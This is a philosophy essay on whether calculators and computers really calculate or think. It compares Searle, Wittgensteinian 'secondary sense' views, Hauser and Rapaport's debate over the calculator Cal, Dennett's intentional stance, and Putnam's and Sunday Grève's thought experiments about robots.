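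A clerk calculates without anyone having to interpret what she does. She consciously goes through the steps of the multiplication, and this explains why she writes 48. A mechanical computer behaves as if it were following rules but, on Searle's account, follows none. He therefore has to explain why people cite programs as causes, for instance when they say that a key had a certain effect because the machine is running one text editor and not another. He thinks that such explanations refer to the programmer's intentions, much as someone might explain why a book begins with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. The comparison suits programs that do what their writers meant, but it suits bugs less well, because people then cite the program to explain something that nobody intended. Searle would have to explain a bug by the physical states of the hardware alone.

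### Facts about devices and facts about words

The secondary-sense view depends on the order in which people learn and explain the uses of a word. If children in some community learned "calculate" from pocket calculators and only later applied it to clerks, the use for machines would come first, and the secondary-sense view would be false of their word. Searle's claim would be unaffected, because the clerks would still follow rules consciously and the circuits would still contain only voltages.

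The two views also differ over Edward, the artificial man whom Hanfling judged by his conduct. For Searle, good conduct doesn't prove understanding, as the man in the Chinese room shows, and what is inside Edward matters a great deal. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, point out that Searle never denied that machines could think. He held that brains are machines that think, and that another machine could too if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. His argument about computing also gives no special place to pleasure or shame. A clerk who didn't care about the answer would still be multiplying, as long as she consciously followed the rule.

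Searle and the Wittgensteinian come closest to agreeing about Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine. Searle can say that the machine is at first like the nail, in that people could describe it as if it calculated, and that its numerals acquire derived meaning when a shopkeeper reads prices off them. The Wittgensteinian would add that one person's reading isn't enough without an established use for numerals.

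### One circuit, two truth tables

A very small circuit is enough to test the claim that users assign the symbols. One example is a gate with two inputs and one output, whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage counts as 1, the gate matches the logical rule AND, which gives 1 only if both digits are 1. If low voltage counts as 1, the same gate matches OR, which gives 1 if at least one digit is 1.

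| Voltages: inputs → output | If high means 1: AND | If low means 1: OR |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If a circuit outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, engineers usually call it an AND gate, because by convention high voltage stands for 1. An engineer who used the opposite convention could call it an OR gate without disagreeing with them about anything in the circuit.

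The adding circuit described earlier also computes a different function if low voltage, rather than high, counts as 1. For 7 + 5, it turned 0111 and 0101 into 1100, with no carry from the last column. On the second reading, the inputs are 1000 and 1010, which are eight and ten. The missing carry now counts as a 1, so the output is 10011, which is nineteen. For every pair of inputs, the circuit on this reading adds the two numbers and then adds one more. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer consistent readings remain as a circuit becomes more complex, but they point out that its function still depends on which voltage counts as true.

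Bishop gives a larger example, in which a program that plays chess against a person can also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, if someone assigns each square of the board to a lamp and each type of piece to a colour. The program is the same in both cases. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices it is part of. The example doesn't quite show this much, because some features of chess remain even when nobody is playing. A chess player who learned the code could read a legal game off the lamps, which she couldn't do if they flashed at random.

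### The device that might be adding 2 and 4

Richard Gipps, a philosopher and clinical psychologist, raises the same doubt about numbers in *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* He imagines an adding device with keys marked 1, 2, 3, + and =. Someone presses 1 + 2 = and the screen shows 3. Because people use the device for sums, Gipps is happy to say it is calculating the sum of 1 and 2. He thinks that if a cat steps on the same keys in a dark room, we may say the device is calculating or not, as we please.

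Gipps doubts that the device performs this particular addition in itself, whatever anyone does with it. If it did, he asks, how could anyone tell that it wasn't instead adding 2 and 4 to get 6? Its "1" might be our 2, or our 10. It might even be making systematic mistakes by its own rules. Gipps doesn't mean these suggestions seriously, but he thinks anyone who believes in calculation apart from use has to be open to them.

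Doubling works because 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b). If the device gets a sum right on the ordinary reading, it also gets it right when each numeral stands for twice its usual number. Multiplying by any other whole number above zero works too. No other kind of reading keeps every sum right, because whatever 1 stands for, 2 has to stand for twice as much, 3 for three times as much, and so on. A subtraction key would not rule out any of these readings, since 2a − 2b equals 2(a − b).

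A multiplication key seems to rule out the doubled reading, on which each numeral stands for twice its usual number. Suppose that 2 × 3 = gives 6. On the doubled reading, the device has multiplied 4 by 6 and got 12, when the right answer is 24. The other multiples fail too. If each numeral stands for c times its usual number, then 1 × 1 = 1 becomes c × c = c, which is true only if c is 1 or 0. If c is 0, every numeral stands for zero, so only the ordinary reading, where c is 1, is left.

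This result depends on the × key standing for multiplication. Someone can keep the doubled numerals by taking × to mean "multiply, then halve", since 4 times 6, halved, is 12. As long as different numerals stand for different numbers, one can reinterpret any further key in the same way. Adding operations makes the unusual readings clumsier, but it rules them out only for someone who has already decided what some of the keys mean.

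### Whether the mathematics is in the machine

Gipps was answering the psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who rejects Bennett and Hacker's claim that computers produce the results of calculation without calculating. In a passage Gipps quotes, Aftab says that "a relationship between abstract mathematical entities is embodied in a physical system", whatever place the computer has in human lives. The doubling example doesn't refute this, because Aftab can say that 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 4 = 6 share a pattern, that the device embodies this pattern, and that people choose only which numbers to attach to it. But then the device does not by itself add 1 and 2 rather than 2 and 4, although people say that it adds 1 and 2.

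Embodying a mathematical relation also seems too weak a test for calculating. Gipps gives the examples of the planets and the sap in a tree. People can describe their movements mathematically, but nobody would say that they calculate. He considers adding that a calculator must be able to do many different sums. This would exclude a device that could do only 1 + 2, but he is unsure what to say about a proper calculator that breaks after two uses.

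In another way, embodying a relation is too hard, because addition covers every pair of numbers and a pocket calculator runs out of digits. Michael Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, argues that a physical computer can only approximate a function from computational neuroscience that requires infinitely precise numbers. He sees no general theory of computation in sight, but he doesn't conclude that computers compute nothing.

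Many philosophers who want a stricter test base it on causation. David Chalmers, for example, requires a system's states to cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, including the states that would have followed from other inputs. Searle's wall fails this test. Its molecules may match the steps of WordStar for a few seconds, but they would not have changed accordingly if a typist had pressed a different key. A calculator passes because pressing different keys would have led to the corresponding results.

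Searle granted that a tighter definition could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer, but he thought his main point, that computation depends on observers, would still hold. Preston, who restates the argument, explains that this is why Searle considered this dependence more fundamental than the example of the wall. The AND/OR circuit supports him up to a point. It meets the causal condition on both readings, because its output depends on its inputs as each truth table requires.

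Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, gives a mechanistic account that does not require a choice between the two tables. He defines a computing system as a mechanism that processes strings of digits, and he counts two states as the same digit if the parts of the mechanism respond to them in the same way. Dewhurst defends this account in *Rejecting the Received View* and accepts that the gate computes neither AND nor OR until someone labels its voltages. He holds that the labels are not part of the computing, since the table of voltages already shows which digits go in and which come out. Similarly, he holds that a machine that could either play chess or predict share prices performs one computation, which people put to two uses, and he could say the same of the chess program and the coloured lights.

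Dewhurst thus has an objective answer to whether a calculator computes, but on the same view the calculator does not add by itself, because the gates it is built from are not AND gates by themselves. It changes strings of digits in a fixed way, and people label the change as addition. Bishop and Nasuto object that even the digits depend on a choice, because someone has to decide where the mechanism ends and which of its states to group together.

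Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate whose logical function depends on how its voltages are grouped into digits. The gate has three ranges of voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium and low both count as 0 and high counts as 1, the gate is AND. If medium and high both count as 1 and low counts as 0, it is OR. These readings differ by more than a swap of labels, because medium is the same digit as low in the first and the same digit as high in the second.

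A second gate of this kind is XOR on the first grouping, giving 1 when exactly one input is 1, and OR on the second. On the first grouping, the two gates together can add a pair of binary digits. XOR gives the units digit and AND gives the carry, so two 1s produce 10, which is binary for two. On the second grouping, the same device is a pair of OR gates, so two 1s produce 11. Shagrir reports a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf that the chance of such differences cancelling out is close to nil in a system with five or more such gates.

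Shagrir claims only that some systems have more than one structure at once, not that walls run word processors. He accepts that causal conditions determine which structures a system has, but he thinks its task determines which of them counts as its computation. On his view, two machines that people use for adding perform the same computation, even if only one of them also works as a pair of OR gates. A supporter of Piccinini could avoid choosing a grouping by replying that the three-range device has three digits. But then the device and an ordinary adding circuit would perform different computations, even when people used both for the same sums.

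According to Shagrir, describing a machine's task requires saying what its states stand for. For a pocket calculator, this comes close to Searle's view, because the calculator's states stand for numbers only because people use them that way. But Shagrir's account doesn't always require a user. He also imagines moving a sensor from a visual task to an auditory one, where a different one of its structures performs the task. If the sensor's states can stand for things in its surroundings without anyone deciding that they do, some machines' states could have meanings that their users did not supply.

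### Meaning through causes

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that symbols mean something to a machine only if they have the right causal connections with what they signify. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005), Hauser explains the proposal with the word "dog". The sight and sound of dogs led a person to use the word, or could lead her to use it now. A computer may store a line of code for "dogs are animals", but dogs play no such causal role in what it stores. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske denied that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense. He held that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

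Hauser prefers Dretske's argument to Searle's. If Searle says that symbols mean nothing to a calculator, and allows no outward test of this, his objection is hard to tell apart from the complaint that calculators aren't conscious. People can check Dretske's condition by finding out what causes the machine to produce its symbols.

Even so, Hauser, who argues that calculators calculate in the same sense as people, thinks the condition is too strict. His first example is Helen Keller, the author who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. If words for visible and audible things had meaning only through seeing and hearing them, many of the words in her books would have meant nothing to her, or much less than they mean to her readers, which Hauser finds absurd. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and that colour is to sight roughly what tone is to hearing.

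A supporter of Dretske can answer that Keller had touch, taste and smell, and could use the words she learned through them to learn others. Hauser allows that a speaker may need some such connections before any of her words can mean anything, but he thinks they can be much less direct than Dretske's argument against machines requires. How direct they must be also matters for language models, which learn many of their words from text written by people who could see and hear.

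Numerals are a harder case for Dretske, because nobody can see or hear the number two, and it doesn't cause anything. Hauser suggests that the condition would have to concern counting. To mean two by "2", one would have to produce it reliably in response to pairs of things. A person cut off from all outer sensation could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum she was doing in her head. A calculator can count key presses and how many times it has repeated a loop of instructions. Hauser thinks this connection is enough for the calculator to mean two by the binary numeral 10.

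If he is right, counting might also provide a reply to Gipps, since a counter that shows 3 after three presses seems to exclude the reading on which 3 stands for six. But each press closes a contact and each release opens it, so three presses are also six changes in the contact, and the number shown rises with both. Müller describes a similar difficulty with the word "gold", which has causal connections with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal. Drawing on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he argues that the right connection depends partly on the speaker's desire to refer to that metal with that word, but a calculator has no such desire.

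Counting and adding are also separate on a calculator. A user enters 2 by pressing one key once, so the 2 in the sum does not come from counting two things. An engineer could connect them by building a calculator on which people entered 2 by pressing a key twice. The numerals in its sums would then be results of counting, but the calculator would still track the changes in the contact as well as the presses.

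Searle thought that no causal connection of this kind would be enough. In 1980, he considered the suggestion that a program might understand if engineers put it in a robot with a camera and limbs. Bishop and Nasuto recount his answer that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols he didn't understand. They also describe a real robot in which a culture of living rat neurons received signals from the surroundings and sent commands to the motors. They report no evidence that the system understood anything, although it is hard to say what behavior would have counted as evidence. In their view, signals have significance only for a living thing that maintains itself and has its own survival at stake.

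## The view that calculators calculate in the same sense as people

The secondary-sense view and Searle's view both add a qualification to the sentence "the calculator adds". Larry Hauser, who defended calculators against Dretske, thinks the sentence needs none. In the exchange that Hauser and Rapaport first held at a philosophy conference in Chicago in 1991, he argues as follows about his own pocket calculator, which he calls Cal:

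1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people accept the first two statements separately. They agree that someone doing long division is thinking, and they don't object when a shopkeeper says that the calculator added up the bill. But most people reject the third statement, even though it follows from the other two. Hauser keeps the premises and gives up the conviction that calculators don't think. He suspects that this conviction comes from theory, or even theology, and compares it with René Descartes's certainty that oysters have no souls. Descartes denied that any animal thinks, because otherwise he would have had to accept that oysters and sponges think too.

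He also notices that philosophers have changed what they require of a mind. They once denied that animals had minds because animals could not do such things as arithmetic. Now that machines do arithmetic, philosophers deny that machines have minds because machines lack emotion and sense perception, which people share with animals. The argument from pleasure, revulsion and shame uses this newer requirement. The change doesn't refute the argument, since a mind might need both arithmetic and feeling, but it gives some reason to suspect that people first decide whom to exclude and then choose the requirement.

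### Whether "calculates" changes its meaning

Hauser's argument is valid only if "calculates" means the same in both premises. Tables have legs, and a harbour office prints a tide table, but it doesn't follow that the office prints something with legs. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of four terms, because an argument of this form should have three terms and using one word in two senses adds a fourth.

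Supporters of the secondary-sense view can object to Hauser that a clerk's calculating is thinking, whereas Cal calculates only in a secondary sense. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) treats similar statements as metaphors, such as that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He suggests that people find it natural to talk this way because tools are extensions of their users' purposes, but that nothing about the tools follows from such talk.

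Hauser replies that Cal follows a procedure he could follow himself. If he worked through Cal's steps by hand, he would be calculating, so he concludes that Cal is calculating too, in the same sense. He doesn't think it matters whether people normally add that way.

This reply assumes that whoever follows the rules knows the symbols are figures, as the adding circuit shows. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil the rules for combining high and low voltages, and the pupil works through the columns for 7 + 5 and writes 1100. She has added two numbers if she knows that the rows are binary numerals, but this is much less clear if she thinks she is arranging black and white beads for a puzzle. In that case her position is similar to that of the man in the Chinese room. Hauser can point to the human computers who did sums without knowing what the figures were for, but they knew that they were dealing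 with figures. Cal knows this only if Hauser is right that counting key presses gives its numerals a meaning.

### Consciousness and autonomy

Critics say Cal lacks consciousness, autonomy, symbols that mean something to it, or enough other mental abilities connected with its arithmetic. Hauser rejects all four objections, though he considers the last two more serious.

According to the objection from consciousness, Cal calculates only if there is something it is like for Cal to do a sum. Hauser answers that nobody can establish who or what else is conscious. If people relied on consciousness to decide who thinks, they ought to doubt whether their neighbours think. They don't doubt this and shouldn't, so they must decide on some other basis. Searle had mocked such replies as feigning anaesthesia. Hauser protests that he isn't denying anyone's experiences, only asking critics to apply their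 criterion to people as well as computers.

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) makes a related criticism of Stevan Harnad, who proposed extending Alan Turing's test for machines. Turing's test requires a machine to converse like a person, and Harnad wanted it to match a person's senses and movements as well. But Harnad also held that there is "no evidence" of consciousness except private experience, so no test of behaviour could make it even probable that a machine thinks. Hauser argues that these positions conflict, because if behaviour is no evidence at all, a robot that catches a ball provides no more evidence of thought than a program that talks about catching one.

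William Rapaport, a computer scientist who commented on Hauser's paper, accepts Hauser's answer but doesn't dismiss experience. He imagines doing a sum in his head while entering it on a calculator. Two processes are then running, and at least the one in his head involves experience. He regards such experience as a side effect of how a process is built, so another system might do the same work without it.

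The objection from autonomy is that computers have no will of their own and can do only what people tell them. Hauser asks how anyone knows that people are different. If people know it by introspection, each knows it only about themselves, and the problem of other minds returns. If introspection is not good evidence of freedom, they can't be sure even that they themselves are free. The critic also has to show that some human acts are free in the required sense and that no computer's acts could be.

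Rapaport adds that people are limited by their physical make-up too. He also offers a counterexample in case the objection means that calculators are predictable. On many models, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives successive powers of the number. The manual often doesn't mention this, so a calculator can surprise its owner, and perhaps its designer. But this doesn't show that it has a will, since dice can surprise people too.

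### Is Hauser's rule fair?

Both replies depend on Hauser's general rule that a test of thinking is unacceptable if people would fail it, or if nobody could check whether they pass, in cases where we believe we know well enough that they think. He says that a critic who applies a test only to machines begs the question.

The rule is about how we tell who thinks, while the objection from consciousness may be about what thinking is. Doctors recognised measles by its rash long before anyone could look for the virus that caused it. Consciousness might likewise be necessary for thinking even if nobody relies on it to pick out thinkers. Hauser can reply that doctors were later able to find the virus, whereas nobody will ever find someone else's consciousness. A critic may answer that she has indirect evidence, because other people have bodies and brains like her own, which she knows go with experience,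 while a calculator is built quite differently. Her evidence is weak, because she is generalising from a single case, but she would be applying the same test to people and machines and getting different answers, which the rule permits.

Some of Wittgenstein's readers would also object to the rule, because they hold that we don't test people at all. Nobody establishes that a classmate can think before asking him for help with a sum, and everyone learned the word "calculate" from what people such as pupils and clerks do. The rule would be unfair to such a reader if Hauser used it to demand evidence that clerks calculate before letting her say anything about machines. He would be assuming that her confidence in clerks rests on evidence, which she denies.

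She still has to say why Cal is left out. If she answers only that people didn't learn the word from calculators, she excludes every newcomer in advance, including a visitor from another planet who keeps accounts. If she says that people usually recheck doubtful sums and mind being wrong, while Cal does neither, she has named a difference that anyone can look for. That answer satisfies Hauser, who asks critics for public, observable differences and describes them with Wittgenstein's phrase "outward criteria". His rule therefore works well against appeals to something hidden and inner, but it weakens an argument from conduct only where people lack the conduct too, as with a bored clerk who adds correctly all day and doesn't care whether the totals are right.

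The claim that we don't test people also fails to distinguish people from all possible machines, because the colleagues of Edward, Hanfling's artificial man, never tested him either. Manufacturers do test pocket calculators, but only to find out whether they give the right results.

### Rapaport's weak and strong senses

Rapaport says he first thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues convinced him Hauser was right. He explains both reactions by distinguishing two senses of "thinking". Thinking in the weak sense means exercising at least one mental ability, while thinking in the strong sense means having all or most of them, roughly what a machine would need to pass Turing's test. In the weak sense, Cal thinks, and Hauser's argument is sound but unexciting. In the strong sense, calculating isn't enough for thinking, and the conclusion that Cal thinks is false.

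For Rapaport, the ambiguity that matters is in "thinks". He notes that "calculating" could mean doing arithmetic or computing in general, and he takes Hauser's argument to need the first reading. He thinks that anything that carries out a procedure for arithmetic calculates in this sense, so he sees no grounds for denying that Cal does. But Cal doesn't understand arithmetic. It can't set itself a problem or interpret its own answer, and it has no idea what adding is. Rapaport believes that engineers could give a more complex computer these abilities, and that each further mental ability would bring it closer to thinking in the strong sense.

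Rapaport also asks how little a device could do and still think in the weak sense. Hauser's argument seems to cover a calculator that can only add, and even one that can add only 2 and 3. Rapaport then describes a cardboard "calculator", an idea he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, with "2 + 3 =" on the front and the answer on the back. He goes on to consider a slip of paper with the whole sum written on it and a book of mathematical tables. He is tempted to draw the line between physical devices that carry out a program and texts that merely record one. This would exclude the cardboard, since all that happens to it is that somebody turns it over.

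Hauser denies that it is unexciting to conclude only that Cal thinks in the weak sense. Searle and Dretske reject even that conclusion, since both say that calculators don't really add and have no mental abilities. Hauser finds this as amazing as Descartes's denial that cats really see and want things.

Hauser also denies that "thinks" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Likewise, he supposes that he and his cat, M.J., have mental properties in the same sense, though he has more of them. M.J. knows where her food bowl is but can't add. If thinking in the strong sense required passing Turing's test, no cat, chimpanzee or porpoise would think as people do. Hauser then argues against his opponents from Searle's principle that one should not multiply meanings beyond necessity.

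The comparison with the lake works against Rapaport, who describes thinking as a spectrum with people at one end and calculators near the other. But whether a word applies can depend on amount. A child with one coin has money but isn't rich, even though being rich is only a matter of having more money. If people sometimes use "thinks" as they use "rich", to mean having enough of something, Rapaport is right that it would be false to say in that sense that Cal thinks. But he needs examples of people using the word that way, and his appeal to Turing's test doesn't provide any.

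Hauser's own definition of "thinking" as having some mental property is also open to objection. His list of perceptual properties includes detecting, along with seeing and hearing, so by his definition a smoke alarm thinks because it detects smoke. Hauser may be willing to accept that result, but anyone who doubts that detecting is a kind of perceiving will say that he assumes what he needed to prove.

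### Is the weak sense a secondary sense?

Rapaport's weak sense lacks the features of Wittgenstein's secondary sense, although both let people say that a calculator thinks without putting it on a level with a mathematician. People can define the weak sense in other words, as having at least one mental ability, whereas a child has no other way to say within the game that her doll is in pain. The weak sense also applies to people, and a teacher could explain it by pointing to a pupil who is doing a sum.

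If Cal thinks in the weak sense, it has a mental ability, whereas nothing about pain follows from what children say of dolls. A Wittgensteinian will therefore ask why Rapaport counts Cal's arithmetic as a mental ability, and distinguishing senses of "thinks" doesn't answer that. Rapaport and Hauser agree about the verb "calculates", and she disagrees with both of them.

Rapaport comes closer to describing a secondary use when he says that thermostats have beliefs, in a very weak sense of "belief". Nobody explains what a belief is by pointing to a thermostat, and someone who knew nothing about people's beliefs would hardly understand Rapaport's remark. But a heating engineer can say the same thing in other words, for instance that a drop in temperature has closed a switch. This suggests that the remark is a metaphor or shorthand more than a secondary use.

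### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett has a more developed reason for attributing beliefs to machines. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical changes through the machine, but there are far too many. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks down, but the best chess programs were already too complex for that, even for their designers. Her best hope is to ask which move is most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has. She then treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance.

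At that time he didn't claim that the computer really has beliefs. One could call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. A supporter of the secondary-sense view could agree with this. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes further and holds that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. On this view, a chess computer declines to take a knight because it knows that it would later lose its rook, and a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. *True Believers* applies the same method to clams, apple trees and even lightning. More recently, the forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* recommends the method as the best available way to explain how language models behave.

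Searle thought that people made this kind of attribution far too easily. He was attacking the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle asked readers to consider what it would mean for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have beliefs in exactly the sense that their spouses and children do. He argued that a theory of the mind has to distinguish minds from other things, and that this distinction can't depend on how an observer chooses to treat them. Otherwise, any observer could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't.

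Dennett raises an even harsher version of the charge against himself. One could say that the lectern in his lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The theory correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new from this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and invented beliefs to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance lets us make predictions that we could not practically make any other way.

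Dennett says that people may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior from its design, so it may seem that the thermostat has beliefs only for people who know less than she does. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement a stockbroker makes as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss something unless they saw that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and that the market would have responded in the same way.

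This reply works better for the stockbroker than for the thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and that physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all of them but absent from the animal's other behaviour. Saying that the animal wants food groups these activities together. A simple thermostat has one kind of input and one switch, so an engineer's description already groups together everything that talk of its beliefs would group.

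Dennett's fuller answer to the objection that his view attributes beliefs too easily is that a thermostat's beliefs amount to very little. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to different equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, then, it believes that something is too much one way or the other. Dennett imagines enabling it to recognise shivering people and hear complaints, teaching it some geography and giving it the job of buying fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which its inner workings would make sense, until in practice only one interpretation fits. He finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins, and he calls the difference between thermostats and people one of degree, though a very great one.

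This also partly answers Gipps's doubt about which numbers an adding device adds. Dennett borrows a comparison with codes from McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. Similarly, an adding machine that also counted out change and detected when the till was short would be much harder to reinterpret. But Dennett concedes that a single interpretation is never guaranteed in principle. A pocket calculator also has none of these connections.

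The intentional stance gives little support to the claim that pocket calculators calculate in the same sense as people. To predict what Cal will show for 7 + 5, we work out the sum and assume that the machine will do what its makers designed it to do. This prediction uses the design stance, and adding that Cal wants to give the right answer does not improve it, just as attributing contentment to the lectern did not improve predictions about the lectern. If a faulty gate makes the display show 13, only the physical stance will predict that result. Dennett's account fits chess programs much better than calculators, so it is not simply a version of Hauser's view.

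Dennett more directly challenges the view that perceiving depends on feeling. He imagines explorers who find unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. The explorers can work out what the creatures need, predict what they will do and credit them with beliefs and perception, even if the creatures perceive by radar. They need not assume that the creatures share any human pleasures or attitudes. A supporter of the secondary-sense view can accept that the predictions succeed and still ask why prediction should settle which word applies. She can add that the explorers began by working out what was good and bad for the creatures, whereas nothing is comparably good or bad for a chess program when it loses its rook.

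## The view that the words could come to apply fully to a machine

Hauser, Searle and the Wittgensteinians disagree about what people can truly say of machines in today's language. Other philosophers have asked what people will be able to say later. These philosophers can grant that a pocket calculator adds only in a derivative sense, but they deny that machines must always be limited to that sense. They disagree about whether the change would come in how people talk, in what people decide, or in the machines.

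### A new usage or a decision

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction about what people would say could come true in more than one way. People might stretch "think" to cover machines, as they stretched "fly" to cover aeroplanes. Or they might grow so used to a secondary use that nobody objected, just as no adult corrects a child who says her doll is hungry. A supporter of the secondary-sense view could therefore have made the same prediction. Anyone arguing that machines will one day think in the primary sense would also have to show that the people who say so will be right.

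Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, examined the arguments on both sides and concluded that none of them worked. His test case is Oscar, a robot "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being. The same psychological laws hold for Oscar and for us, so his counterparts of beliefs, wishes and sensations affect one another and his behaviour as ours do, although he has electronic parts where we have nerve cells. When a robot of this kind faces something red, a switch that Putnam calls flip-flop 72 turns on, and the robot says that it sees something red. If it later finds out that it was wrong, it says that the thing only looked red. Putnam puts the robot's "sensation" of red in what he calls raised-eyebrow quotes and asks whether we could drop them.

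These robots know no more about their switches than the ancient Greeks knew about nerves. A robot can say that something looks red without giving any reason, but it needs evidence and a theory before it can say that flip-flop 72 is on. If robot scientists eventually discovered this switch, Putnam expects that robot philosophers would argue over whether seeing red is the same thing as having the switch on. So it is too quick to conclude that Oscar doesn't see because he has only switches inside him, since a surgeon who opens a person's head finds only nerve cells.

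Putnam also rejects the argument that a robot only plays back its behaviour as a gramophone record plays back music, so that anyone who laughs at its joke is enjoying the programmer's wit. He asks us to imagine a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn and learns our culture by growing up among people. If it later invents a joke, the programmer wrote a system that could produce jokes, but didn't write that joke. He adds that such arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers chose their behaviour in advance. If we discovered that superintelligent beings had made us and foreseen everything we say, the same arguments would imply that we aren't conscious. This point also counts against Long's claim that the android Harry's goals are ultimately his designers' goals.

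Putnam also finds the arguments in Oscar's favour unconvincing. Some philosophers held that a word such as "angry" gets its whole meaning from an everyday theory of how people behave. On their view, Oscar would be angry in our sense because the theory would be true of him too. But people also use such words to report their own states. If "pain" were only a term in a theory that might turn out false, it would be reasonable to say "I think I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure", and Putnam finds that absurd.

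Putnam then imagines that the robots build robots of their own, and that a robot philosopher wonders whether these are conscious. The philosopher already has a full physical and psychological description of them, and Putnam sees no reason to think that a hidden fact remains. He thinks we are in the same position with Oscar. Whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Once we have accepted robots, we can find out whether one is conscious just as we find out about a neighbour. Putnam would accept them, because he thinks discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts is as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

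If that is a good reason for treating Oscar as one of us, it may also be a good reason for thinking that Oscar already is one, which is a difficulty for Putnam. People may also never make the decision. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought that Putnam was too ready "to give robots the vote", though he didn't doubt that in an actual case we might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly. The colleagues of Edward, Hanfling's artificial man, accepted him in this way, without making any decision.

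The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) leaves less for people to decide. They are free to use "means what it says" so that it requires feelings, and then no robot without sensations means what it says. But they can't decide what gives words their meaning, which on this account is their place in a complex network that connects them with things. If we had a real robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars*, we would act on what it told us, and treating its words as noises would do us serious harm. Ignoring a smoke alarm would also do serious harm, so the harm alone proves little. The alarm differs from C-3PO because its one signal has no place in a network of other words.

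### A machine that shares the human form of life

Sunday Grève thinks our present concepts would already cover a suitable machine. People who met one would be right to say that it sees, without having to decide anything first. By "machine" he means a digital computer made mainly from non-living materials such as silicon or plastic. He is answering what he calls the biological objection, that machines can't have the kind of mind typical of human beings because such a mind requires life and machines are not alive.

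He finds an answer in Wittgenstein's remark about the stone and the fly. Wittgenstein adds that a corpse, like the stone, seems to us quite inaccessible to pain. Someone may object that our attitudes to the living and the dead can't differ merely because living things move in certain ways. Wittgenstein replies that this is a case of the transition "from quantity to quality". Sunday Grève takes him to mean that enough lifelike behaviour amounts to a difference in kind, without a further ingredient called life. Other readings are possible. Flies are alive and corpses are not, so a reader who thinks that life is what matters, as Long does, can accept both examples.

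Sunday Grève admits that behaving like a living human being isn't enough for having a mind, because otherwise a string puppet would have one if someone worked it well enough. The puppet lacks a form of life, which he describes as "objectively nothing but a pattern of activity". He explains this with Wittgenstein's example of a man who points at a blue vase and means its shape, not its colour. Pointing at the shape need not differ from pointing at the colour in any finger movement or inner process. We say that he pointed at the shape because of what happened before and after, such as a friend having asked him how to draw it. Hope depends on its surroundings in the same way, so nobody could hope ardently for one second regardless of what came before or after. People first found such patterns in living things, but on this account something that isn't alive could exhibit them too.

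An ordinary puppet has no suitable before and after, because its activity stops when the performance ends. But if a team of operators worked in shifts to control a figure by radio for sixty years, sending it to school, to work and to its friends' weddings, the pattern would be complete from outside. Sunday Grève could answer that the activity belongs to the operators, not the figure. That seems right, but it adds a condition to the pattern. One must also know where the activity comes from, which might require opening the figure's head to look for a receiver.

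The radio puppet matters because Sunday Grève's main argument is meant to show that what is in the head makes no difference. He imagines a history in which roughly equal numbers of human beings and humanoid robots have always lived together. Their bodies are alike except for the central nervous system, and for thousands of years nobody has seen a brain or noticed that there are two groups. When they discover the difference, neither group has a good reason to say that the other was never intelligent or sentient, because their words developed to describe whatever the two groups share. He adds that our own psychological words also developed among people who knew next to nothing about brains. He concludes that the two sets of concepts are the same in every way that matters here, so ours would apply to such robots too. He can deal with the radio puppet by requiring that whatever is in the robot's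 head produce its conduct, and this still doesn't require the robot to be alive.

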